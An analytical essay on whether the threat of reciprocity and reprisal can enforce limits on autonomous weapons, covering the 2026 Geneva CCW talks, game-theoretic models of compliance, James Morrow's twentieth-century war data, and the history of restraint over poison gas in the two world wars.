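# Reciprocity and reprisal as enforcement for limits on autonomous weapons, and the risk of escalation

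## Autonomous weapons, reprisal and the missing enforcer

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Navies have carried simple ones for decades, and a range of increasingly autonomous systems have appeared in the war in Ukraine. Governments have discussed for thirteen years in Geneva whether to limit such weapons by treaty, and in November 2026 they postponed the decision again.

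Even a good treaty on autonomous weapons would face an old problem, because no police force can make states at war keep a rule while the fighting lasts. When states have kept such rules, it has often been because they expected the enemy to retaliate for a breach. That expectation helped keep gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and it sometimes protected prisoners. It is much less clear whether it could also hold limits on autonomous weapons without pulling both sides into a bigger war than either wanted.

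### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is the common one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons against their legal critics, traces versions of it to the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which drafts text for the Geneva talks, uses a similar definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), where the weapon is one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. The group added that a weapon still fits this definition if a human sets the target parameters. So a drone that a commander tells to look for one type of tank is still an autonomous weapon, because the software determines which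 tank it hits, and when.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person looks at the target and decides to attack it, even if that person is hundreds of kilometres away and the aircraft flies itself for most of the trip. The difference can be small. A human has chosen the target if a pilot picks out a truck and the drone homes in on it after losing its radio link, but not if the drone loses its link, searches the road and selects a truck itself.

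Automatic missile defence is the awkward case for limits on autonomous weapons. Most navies mount close-in weapon systems, guns that fire on incoming missiles faster than a crew could approve each shot. These are autonomous weapons under the common definition, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* counts them as such, along with missiles that home in on radar signals and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Crews keep these guns on the ship they protect and use them against objects flying towards it. The weapons that worry campaigners instead go out and search for targets, and their users, as the ICRC put it in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), probably will not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where".

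Sources disagree on whether autonomous weapons that search for their own targets have already been used in combat. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere. That same month, the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo reported that UN and ICRC officials could not confirm that anyone had ever used them. Differing definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. The rest comes from the difficulty of getting evidence, since a drone strike looks much the same from the ground whether a person or a machine chose the target.

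### Four ways to answer an enemy

A limit on autonomy is a rule or policy that restricts what autonomous weapons may attack, where, for how long, or whose approval they need. A breach is an act that breaks such a limit or a law of war, and it is only a suspected breach until somebody confirms it. Suppose two countries, North and South, are fighting along a border, and each has announced that its autonomous drones will attack vehicles but never people.

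Reciprocity means matching the other side's restraint or breaches. For example, South does not use drones against North's infantry as long as North does not use them against South's.

A state responds in kind when it answers a breach by breaking the same rule. For example, North's drones begin to hunt infantry, and South reprograms its own to do the same.

The ICRC's online casebook defines a reprisal as a breach of the laws of war that is exceptionally tolerated because it is meant to make the enemy stop its own breach. If North's soldiers shoot prisoners, for example, South might lawfully respond, after protesting and giving warning, by issuing its troops with expanding bullets, which the laws of war forbid, and promising to withdraw them once the killings end. South could never lawfully shoot North's prisoners in return, because the law forbids reprisals against prisoners, the wounded,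 civilians and certain other people and things. The remaining conditions are strict, and the ICRC sees a trend towards outlawing the practice.

Return fire is force used in self-defence against an attacker. If a North battery shells a South trench and South's artillery destroys the battery, neither side has broken a rule, and South needs no special permission.

The difference between a response in kind and a reprisal matters in practice for autonomous weapons. North and South only announced a policy, so South can drop it without breaking the law, provided that each attack still obeys the ordinary laws of war. If the two countries had written the limit into a treaty, dropping it could be unlawful unless South met the conditions for a reprisal. A treaty would therefore make the limit firmer but also make it harder to respond to a breach.

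### The limits on offer

The narrowest proposal is that no machine should decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Their statement was political and had no means of verification. The Geneva talks do not cover the subject because they deal with conventional weapons.

A second proposal would stop machines from selecting people as targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers treaty language against any system that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC proposes this because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*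 disputes this, arguing that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and that software can already recognise raised hands and a dropped rifle. It also argues that the law requires less of a pilot, who cannot see the wounded well, than of an infantryman standing over them. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a machine should be held to the pilot's standard or the infantryman's. The article's comparison with the pilot is easier to accept for a weapon flying high over an armoured column than for one hovering over a trench.

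Others want a person to approve each strike. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire, according to a Swissinfo report cited in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Read strictly, this rule would ban all autonomous weapons, since a weapon that needs approval for every strike is not autonomous. The ICRC, by contrast, says it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. The Geneva experts settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is looser still. Turkey said in its remarks on the experts' final report, according to a United Nations transcript, that such words should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

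The experts' draft of December 2025 asked states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. It also asked them to ensure that a human could switch the weapon off in time and that the weapon could not significantly rewrite its own mission. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A tank does not change in that way, and the ship's gun, which shoots at missiles, would easily meet this limit.

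These proposals differ in how easily an enemy could detect a violation. A country might notice that the other side's drones had flown outside an agreed zone, but it would find it far harder to tell that no human had triggered an attack.

### Geneva, November 2026

Nuclear weapons aside, the forum for discussing limits on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States attach protocols to it on particular weapons. One of the five so far banned blinding lasers before their use had spread, a precedent the ICRC often cites. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal.

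In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Support for turning those elements into a treaty then grew. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC repeated their joint call for bans and restrictions in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

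That consensus had required concessions. The ICRC had already noted that the draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer included a restriction to objects that are military by nature. At a meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

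The same transcript records several states' positions. Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also asked for one and wanted a binding instrument, though it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France could accept a negotiating mandate but would settle for whatever states could agree on. China, speaking briefly, favoured developing rules within the convention and a "mutually acceptable" mandate. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, thought the weapons could reduce harm, and held that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States praised the experts' definition and asked for several more years of work, much of it on how existing law applies.

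By the autumn, the treaty's supporters outnumbered its opponents. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, and a group of seven countries wanted one in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the review conference, which opened on 16 November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A wire report published by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), named the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, as opponents.

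Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and delegates spent the week in informal session. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracked the text through the final night. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold blames Russia and the United States together in his headline and describes both as weakening the text during the week, but the objections he reports from those last hours are Russian.

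On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028, without settling whether it will bind anyone. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should separate weapons that the law forbids from those that states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The campaigners have the stronger argument, at least on the text, because a state that would not accept the word "negotiate" can still veto everything that follows.

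The new work does not start until 2027, and discussion has meanwhile turned to moving the talks outside the convention. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), published on 24 November, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to seek binding rules elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked. The model is the Oslo Process, through which like-minded governments wrote the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. No one had launched a counterpart for autonomous weapons when Rauf spoke, and he thought that would depend on how the next two years go. South Africa, which wants a treaty, had warned in September against moving the talks. The Oslo route also has a drawback, since the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions ban.

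### Who would enforce a limit

The experts' draft of December 2025 gives some idea of how states would have policed a protocol if the Geneva talks had produced one. Each state would have investigated incidents involving its own weapons through internal mechanisms, and suppressed violations by people under its jurisdiction. That may work for a soldier who disobeys orders, but it does little about a government that has decided to let its drones hunt people.

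There is also little authority above the government to appeal to. The UN Security Council can order a state to stop, but the United States and Russia, which resisted the treaty hardest, can each veto such an order. Courts can try individuals, but usually years later and usually only those who have been arrested. Neither the Council nor the courts are likely to change a commander's immediate decisions.

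If a limit on autonomous weapons is to hold during a war, the pressure to keep it has to come from the enemy, the only party that is present, armed and directly harmed by a breach. Whether states would gain from these limits is a separate question.

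## How the threat of a response in kind can hold a rule

The main way to enforce a limit on an enemy is to threaten to drop the limit too. Game theorists study this kind of threat with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking a rule, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it.

Suppose North and South can each keep their drones away from infantry or let them hunt. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both hunt, each gets 1. If one hunts while the other holds back, the hunter gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, North should hunt no matter what South does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. South reasons the same way, so both hunt and get 1, when they could have had 3 by holding back.

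### How much the future has to count

A war has many rounds, so North also has to think about how a breach will hurt it later. Let *w* be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one. If *w* is 1/2, the next round counts half as much, the round after that a quarter as much, and so on. The weight is low when a government is impatient or thinks the war may end before the next round.

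Suppose South will answer a single breach by hunting for the rest of the war. North gains 2 in the round when it breaks the limit, getting 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Those losses add up to 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ and so on, or 2*w*/(1 − *w*). They equal or exceed the gain when *w* is at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat begins with restraint and then copies the other side's last move, so its punishment is shorter. If North hunts for one round and then stops, it gains 2. In the next round South copies the breach, and North gets 0 instead of 3. Both sides then return to restraint. Weighted by *w*, North's loss is 3*w*, so *w* has to be at least 2/3 to deter the breach.

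How long a round lasts depends on how quickly a side can notice a breach and answer it. Suppose the war has a one in ten chance of ending each month. If South can answer within a month, *w* is 0.9 and either threat works. If South needs six months, *w* falls to about 0.53, which is just enough for the permanent threat but too little for tit-for-tat.

A bigger temptation has a similar effect. If hunting alone were worth 6 instead of 5, the permanent threat would need a weight of at least 0.6. Tit-for-tat could never work, because North would gain 3 now and lose 3 later, and later losses always count for less. Neither threat works if both sides know which round is the last. Nothing deters a breach in that round, so nothing deters one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Governments rarely know when a war will end, but a side on the verge of victory comes close to knowing.

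South must also be willing to carry out its threat. With the permanent threat it would be, because once each side expects the other to hunt, neither gains by stopping alone. Tit-for-tat is less credible. If both sides play it and North breaches once, South copies the breach, North copies South's answer, and the two take turns getting 5 and 0. South then averages 2.5 a round, when it could have 3 a round by letting the first breach pass. When *w* is above 2/3, South does better to let it pass. So the long future that makes tit-for-tat deter North also gives South a reason not to retaliate. A false alarm can start the same cycle without any breach.

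In the repeated game, it is also stable for both sides to hunt from the first day, so restraint can last but is not guaranteed. History seems to fit this. The Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, a series from the US military academy at West Point, concluded that reciprocity works best where fighters expect to deal with each other again and recognise the same rules. It tends to collapse where they see the enemy as outside their moral community.

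### Soldiers who never meet twice

The repeated game treats a country as a single player that remembers past rounds. But soldiers often break the laws of war on their own initiative, and they rarely face the same opponent again. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, modeled soldiers with a separate game. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) gives the formal version.

In Morrow's model, soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs, and each either keeps a rule or breaks it. Each gets 0 if both keep it and −1 if both break it. A soldier who keeps the rule while the other breaks it gets a negative payoff, which Morrow calls vulnerability. A soldier who breaks it alone gets a positive payoff, the temptation, minus a personal reluctance that is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across each army. So some soldiers would loot or shoot a prisoner if they could get away with it, and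 others would not do it even then.

If the temptation is 0.2, the vulnerability is −1.1, and a soldier expects a share *s* of the enemy to break the rule, then keeping the rule is worth −1.1*s* on average. Breaking it is worth −*s* + (1 − *s*)(0.2 − *r*), where *r* is the soldier's reluctance. The least reluctant soldiers break the rule and the rest keep it. Because reluctance varies evenly, the share who break it equals the reluctance of the soldier who is exactly undecided. If both armies behave alike and both expect this correctly, *r* equals *s* for that soldier. Setting the two payoffs equal then gives *s*² − 1.1*s* + 0.2 = 0, so *s* is 0.23 or 0.87.

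So there are three possible outcomes, in which 23%, 87% or 100% of soldiers break the rule. In the third, each soldier is sure the enemy will break the rule. Breaking it then gives −1 and keeping it gives −1.1, so even the most reluctant soldier breaks it.

The payoffs are the same in all three outcomes, and only the expectations differ. A soldier with a reluctance of 0.5 would never break the rule against a law-abiding enemy. If that soldier expects 23% of the enemy to break the rule, keeping it is worth −0.25 and breaking it −0.46, so the soldier keeps it. If the soldier expects 87% to break it, keeping it is worth −0.96 and breaking it −0.91, so the soldier breaks it too.

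The 87% outcome is also much less secure than the others. If soldiers expect slightly fewer breaches than that, some of them go back to keeping the rule, which lowers expectations further, until the share settles at 23%. If they expect slightly more, the share climbs to 100%. It is better to think of 87% as a tipping point, and what happens to it as vulnerability grows is striking:

| Vulnerability | Share breaking the rule when restraint holds | Tipping point | Share after collapse |
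|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 23% | 87% | 100% |
| −1.3 | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| −1.5 | no such outcome | none | 100% |

At −1.1, restraint would collapse only after an army heard a great many atrocity stories. At −1.3, a few more than usual would be enough. At −1.5, the equation has no solution and everyone breaks the rule, because being the only one to keep it is too dangerous.

Players in this game do not punish each other, because the same pair never meets twice. A soldier who shoots a medic today will not face retaliation from the same enemy tomorrow. Morrow therefore wrote that "strategic expectations, not reciprocity" drive behaviour on the battlefield. A breach that looks like revenge may be a precaution against a breach the soldier expects from the enemy.

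Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* (2014) gives two examples from the Second World War. On the river Roer, an American medic put on his Red Cross bib, made sure the Germans had seen it, and fetched a wounded man from the bank in a wheelbarrow. Soldiers on both sides shouted to hold fire, though one German kept shooting. On the Pacific island of Peleliu, another American medic carried a carbine and refused to wear the cross because he thought it would only make him a target. The law protected both men equally, but they expected different behavior from the enemy.

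### What governments add

Morrow also modelled how governments try to discipline their own soldiers. A government pays to monitor its troops and loses each soldier it locks up. In the model, it either monitors enough to stop every breach or does not monitor, depending on what monitoring costs. If the temptation is 0.2 and the punishment is 1, a 20% chance of detection is enough, because the expected punishment cancels the gain even for a soldier with no reluctance to break the rule. Real armies do not stop every breach, but the model helps to explain why some governments hardly try to.

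A third game, between the governments, adds the threat of a response in kind. The governments fight a series of battles, each of which moves one side a step closer to total victory, and either can give up at any point. Before each battle, each government decides how many of its soldiers will break a rule. Breaches raise its chance of winning that battle and also raise the costs of fighting for both sides.

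A government gains from a breach if the extra chance of winning the battle, multiplied by what that battle is worth, exceeds what the government loses through the breach. Suppose the whole war is worth 1, and a breach adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning today's battle but brings a loss of 0.01. The government then gains if winning today rather than losing is worth more than 0.2. A battle is worth most when one side is about to win the war. Morrow therefore expected that governments would mostly break a rule early or not at all, and that any late first breach would come from the winning side.

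If neither government gains from breaking the rule, no threat is needed. If each would gain by breaking it alone but both lose when both break it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of a response in kind can hold the rule. That threat is not enough when a rule favours one side so much that the other gains by breaking it even after the enemy responds. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, reads Morrow's theory in roughly this way: a law of war holds when the enemy's retaliation would be worse than the temporary gain from a breach. Morrow's draft treats an agreement as unlikely to hold when a rule is this lopsided, though he later allowed that reciprocity might be used even then.

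Treaties matter in all three games because each side learns from them what to expect. Governments that do not mean to keep a rule have some reason not to ratify it, so ratification helps show which enemies will keep it. Ratification is weaker evidence when a government signs any treaty it is offered.

### What happened in the wars of the twentieth century

Morrow tested these ideas on the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He published the first results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). Many of the detailed figures are in draft chapters of his book, which were among the readings for a law seminar at New York University (IILJ, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, 2009).

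He treated each side's conduct toward the other as a separate case, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. For each case, he and his assistants graded how serious and how frequent the breaches were, each from 1 to 4, and then sorted the results into four levels. Full compliance meant no reported breaches, and high compliance meant minor or rare ones. Low compliance meant frequent major breaches, and noncompliance meant so many that the rule was almost irrelevant. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

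The two sides in a pair usually behaved alike, at the same level in 54% of cases and within one level of each other in 93%. Each side may have been responding to the other, or both may have been reacting to the same brutal war. The grades cover each war as a whole, so they cannot show which side moved first.

Compliance differed more by subject than by anything else. From best to worst, the order was:

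1. chemical and biological weapons
2. ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. aerial bombing
5. cultural property
6. the wounded
7. prisoners of war
8. civilians

Morrow explains this order by how easily individuals can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless commanders hand it out, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Captains and pilots fall in between. Where individuals can break a rule, their breaches also make it harder to see what their government intends. Morrow (2014) calls this "noise" in the published version of the chapter, *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*.

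The explanation is plausible, but part of the good record on gas comes from how the data were coded. Morrow assumed that a country had not used gas if specialist histories did not mention it, and he counted that as compliance even for countries that had no gas. He found breaches in only 23 of the 102 pairs of enemies he compared on gas. In those 23 pairs, the two sides' conduct differed more than on any other subject, so when the ban on gas was broken, often only one side broke it.

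How well the threat of a response in kind can hold limits on autonomous weapons may depend on who can change the types of target a drone may attack. If only a headquarters can, hunting infantry takes an order from above, much as using gas does. If a platoon can do it on a laptop, a ban on targeting people is closer to the rules on prisoners, and each side will have to guess whether an attack reflects policy or the actions of a few angry soldiers.

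Treaties seem to have made responses to violations stronger. Morrow estimated how much a side's conduct worsened when its enemy went from high compliance to noncompliance. This response was 28 to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, though a note in the draft puts the lowest figure at 26%. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were also more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to other governments' conduct.

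On the four subjects where individuals have least scope (gas, ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing), Morrow found that both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs that had both ratified (59 of 104), against 37% of pairs in which neither had (44 of 119). The gap comes from bombing, which Morrow treated as a subject with no treaty in force. All 80 bombing pairs therefore fall into the unratified group, and both sides complied fully in only 20 of them. Without them, the unratified figure rises to 62% (24 of 39). The evidence for treaties is better on the other four subjects. Morrow's combined score for a pair, which runs from 2 when both sides comply fully to 8 when neither complies at all, averaged 4.4 where both had ratified and 5.1 where neither had.

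The daily risk of a first breach fell by more than half within the first month of a war and by about seven-eighths within a year. Once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would break it too was almost five in six within five days and 95% within a month. As the IILJ draft acknowledges, this does not prove that the second breach was retaliation, since both armies may simply have started fighting in earnest.

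Morrow was wrong about late breaches. He found nine cases in which a side committed its first serious breach of a rule after more than a year of war, and that side was not clearly winning in any of them. Neither side was ahead in five of the nine.

He also looked at 17 cases in which a side broke a rule heavily and early although his statistics suggested it should not have. He judged that in 11 of them the breach benefited that side even if the victim responded. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to bomb anyone back. France seized German merchant ships in 1914, while the British kept the German fleet in harbour. The threat of a response in kind does little to deter a breach when the victim lacks the means to carry it out.

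There was little sign that armies answered a breach of one rule by breaking another. Morrow compared one side's unexpectedly good or bad conduct on each subject with the other side's conduct on every other subject. Only 5 of the 28 correlations were statistically significant even by a loose standard, and chance would produce about 3. Two of the 5 were in the opposite direction from what reciprocity would predict. In 2009 he took this as weak evidence of "firewalls" that stop a breach of one rule from spreading to others. He seems to have been more cautious by 2014, as the index of his *Order within Anarchy* lists a "lack of statistical evidence for" them. A method that finds no pattern across a century could easily miss one in individual wars.

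Responses did not closely match the breaches either. The two sides' conduct moved together, but often by different amounts, and the draft concludes that reciprocity in war is "not a tit-for-tat process". Sometimes the victim lacked the means to respond, or chose not to, as UN forces did over the treatment of the wounded in Korea. In other cases it may have misjudged what the enemy had done, or its own soldiers may have gone further than their government wanted. The precise exchange of the repeated game therefore describes real wars poorly, even where the threat of a response is real.

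### Does reciprocity improve compliance?

Morrow thinks that the threat of a response in kind can hold a rule. The ICRC disagrees, at least about making restraint conditional. In a 2024 report on the challenges facing the laws of war, it said it is a fallacy that one side need comply only if the other does, and that the law could not survive the "downward spiral of non-compliant reprisals" that would follow. Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions, warned long before that reprisals rarely solve the original problem and draw those who use them into a vicious circle.

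The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different cases. When a threat works, there is no reprisal to study. The reprisals that the ICRC sees come from conflicts in which the threat has already failed, and they could spiral almost every time even if the threat usually worked. Morrow's data have the advantage of including conflicts in which both sides kept the rule, but they cannot show why the sides did so. They may have feared retaliation, held back for other reasons, or never wanted to break the rule. Morrow himself says he cannot tell how often reciprocity succeeded.

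A 2010 study of Afghanistan, often cited in this argument, examined what happened in districts where the NATO-led force had caused civilian casualties. An incident that killed two civilians led on average to about one additional insurgent attack over the next six weeks, and violence stayed higher for months. The effect was local and strongest in Pashtun areas. Attacks probably increased because bereaved people joined the insurgents. This is good evidence that harming civilians creates enemies, and it counts against the idea that harsh reprisals will frighten a population into submission.

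The study is much weaker evidence on whether a threat of reprisal can hold a rule. It measured what followed civilian casualties, whatever their cause, and not the effect of a threat made in advance. The insurgents were also not a government with soldiers to protect and a policy to change. Two armies that have each agreed not to attack infantry with drones are in a different position, because each can order its forces to stop and expect something in return.

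Fear of retaliation may also work through public opinion. A survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that states and soldiers still judge fairness in war by what the other side does, although the Geneva Conventions formally reject making restraint conditional on the enemy's. Even if the ICRC is right about what the law should require, it may still have to work with armies that think this way.

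Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, raises other problems. Chilton finds it hard to follow exactly how Morrow tested each hypothesis. He points out that Morrow studied only wars between states, which had become rarer than civil wars, though the war in Ukraine makes that objection less serious now. His strongest point is that if ratification matters because it shows who intends to comply, it shows very little once almost everyone has ratified, as with the Geneva Conventions of 1949. He suggests that a new treaty, perhaps on drones or cyberattacks, would reveal more about what each government will accept, but only if nobody bullies reluctant governments into joining.

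After Geneva, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face a choice between a weak text and a stronger one. If the text were weak enough for every state to accept, ratifying it would be little evidence that a state meant to keep it. Ratifying a stronger treaty negotiated outside the convention would be better evidence, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out. In any war between a member and a non-member, only one side would have ratified, and in Morrow's data such pairs had the worst record. Their conduct matched less closely, and they committed more breaches overall, than pairs in which both sides or neither had ratified.

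## Chemical weapons: when fear of retaliation held and when it did not

Morrow ranked gas first for compliance, yet armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second World War, the Japanese army used it in China, while Britain and Germany left their stocks in storage. Comparing these cases gives some idea of when the threat of retaliation in kind works.

### Ypres, 1915

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. All the major powers except the United States and Japan had ratified an 1899 declaration against projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. According to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020), Germany argued that gas from a cylinder does not come from a projectile. This defence was weak because the Hague rules of the time also banned poison. Each side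 later argued that the old limits no longer applied because the other had used gas first.

Within hours of the German gas attack at Ypres, the French army decided to respond in kind. The French government considered that the attack had released France from its promise, and left the matter to the generals. The historian Olivier Lepick describes what followed in a chapter of *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017). France had bought its liquid chlorine from Germany before the war and could make very little of its own, so it filled shells with carbon tetrachloride. It fired more than 420,000 of them in Champagne in September 1915, then gave them up because they were too weak. Britain released gas at Loos the same month. The first French chlorine cloud came only in February 1916, ten months after Ypres.

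In repeated-game terms, Germany was strongly tempted to use gas, which might break the deadlock in the trenches, and it expected retaliation to be slow because it knew the state of French industry. Retaliation did not restore restraint. French units alone carried out 51 cloud attacks, and by the end of the war about a quarter of the shells fired by both sides contained chemicals, according to von Hippel (2022). Gas caused about 1.29 million casualties, of whom some 7% died.

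In June 1915 France ordered far more lethal shells, filled with hydrocyanic acid, but postponed using them. Lepick notes that firing them would have obviously violated the 1899 declaration. French guns first fired them at Verdun in February 1916, so this last restraint lasted about eight months.

The anger also threatened the rule against killing prisoners. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major who survived one of the attacks near Ypres, wrote in his diary the next day that his regiment's motto was now "No prisoners". Morrow found little sign across the century that breaking one rule led to breaking others. One diary does not overturn that finding, but it shows how the process could start.

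### A promise not to strike first

Twenty-six states signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, according to *Force versus law* (2010), an article on the Red Cross and gas warfare. The protocol banned the use of poison gas in war without exception, but Britain, France and others ratified it with reservations, under which the ban would not bind them towards an enemy that had not joined or that broke it first. For these states the protocol became a promise not to use gas first, and they could lawfully keep stocks of gas and threaten to use them.

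The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (Moon, 1996) describes how the army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups blocked it in the Senate. Japan did not ratify until 1970, so the protocol bound neither country when they went to war in 1941.

### Warnings, and what the enemy believed

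In the spring of 1942 the Soviet government told Britain that it feared a German gas attack. On 10 May Churchill said on the radio that Britain would treat such an attack "exactly as if it were used against ourselves" and would use its air superiority to carry gas warfare to military targets across Germany. Germany answered that the British people would then suffer a fearful revenge.

German chemists had by then discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything from the previous war, and the Allies did not know about them. In May 1943 Hitler discussed using gas against the Soviet army with Otto Ambros, the industrial chemist in charge of producing tabun. Ambros warned that the Allies could make more gas. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, but Ambros persuaded him, wrongly, that the Allies knew of it and could outproduce Germany there too. Von Hippel suggests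 that Ambros may have believed this because he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related chemicals. The censors were protecting work on the insecticide DDT.

Other German worries had a firmer basis. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, testified after the war that the army depended on horses for transport and that Allied gas would have crippled its supplies, according to Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. Still, Germany held back in 1943 partly because it was mistaken about the enemy's arsenal, and Hitler might have been harder to deter if he had been better informed.

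Roosevelt made a similar promise to China on 5 June 1942, threatening Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it kept using gas there. The United States did not then have enough gas in the Pacific to carry out this threat, and Japan's use of blistering and vomiting agents in China increased from 1942 through 1943, as Walter Grunden shows in his chapter of the volume by Friedrich and colleagues.

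Roosevelt repeated the warning in 1943, by which time the Allies were advancing across the Pacific. Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, told American interrogators in 1946 that the warning had strengthened his view that gas warfare would be disastrous for Japan, given American industrial capacity. Tojo was about to stand trial and had good reason to present himself as a restraining influence, so Japan's actions are better evidence than his testimony. In the summer of 1944 the army recalled its gas munitions from the field to rear depots so that no isolated, desperate unit could use them and bring on full-scale retaliation. The army was also prepared to overlook small, local uses of gas by the Allies.

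The Allies refused to extend the threat of gas retaliation to other crimes. When a Jewish campaign group asked the United States to use it to stop the extermination of Europe's Jews, the military planners advised against it. According to *Pressing at the Limits*, they expected that the killing would continue regardless and that carrying out the threat would start an unrestricted gas war.

### What the Allies accepted as proof

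The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, had a stated policy of treating a gas attack on any ally as an attack on Britain or the United States. Japan had attacked China with gas on an estimated 886 to 2,091 occasions, causing between about 37,000 and 80,000 casualties, yet neither Britain nor the United States retaliated. Moon (1996) notes that people usually describe American policy as automatic retaliation, but that American conduct sometimes conflicted with the declared policy.

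Part of the reason is the standard of proof. Churchill's warning of 1942 applied only if the British were "satisfied" that Hitler had used gas. In *Holding Their Breath*, a book on Allied policy, the historian M. Girard Dorsey found that a decision to retaliate had to rest on solid knowledge, not scattered reports, that the enemy was using gas as an approved tactic. Richard Overy, who reviewed the book in EuropeNow, agrees that the Allies had no such hard evidence even for China.

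This standard worked well on Guadalcanal. Japanese soldiers used toxic smoke against American troops there on 23 and 28 January 1943. Grunden thinks these were probably the acts of a few desperate men, and the United States did not retaliate with gas. A policy of automatic retaliation could have started a gas war over two incidents that Tokyo had probably not ordered.

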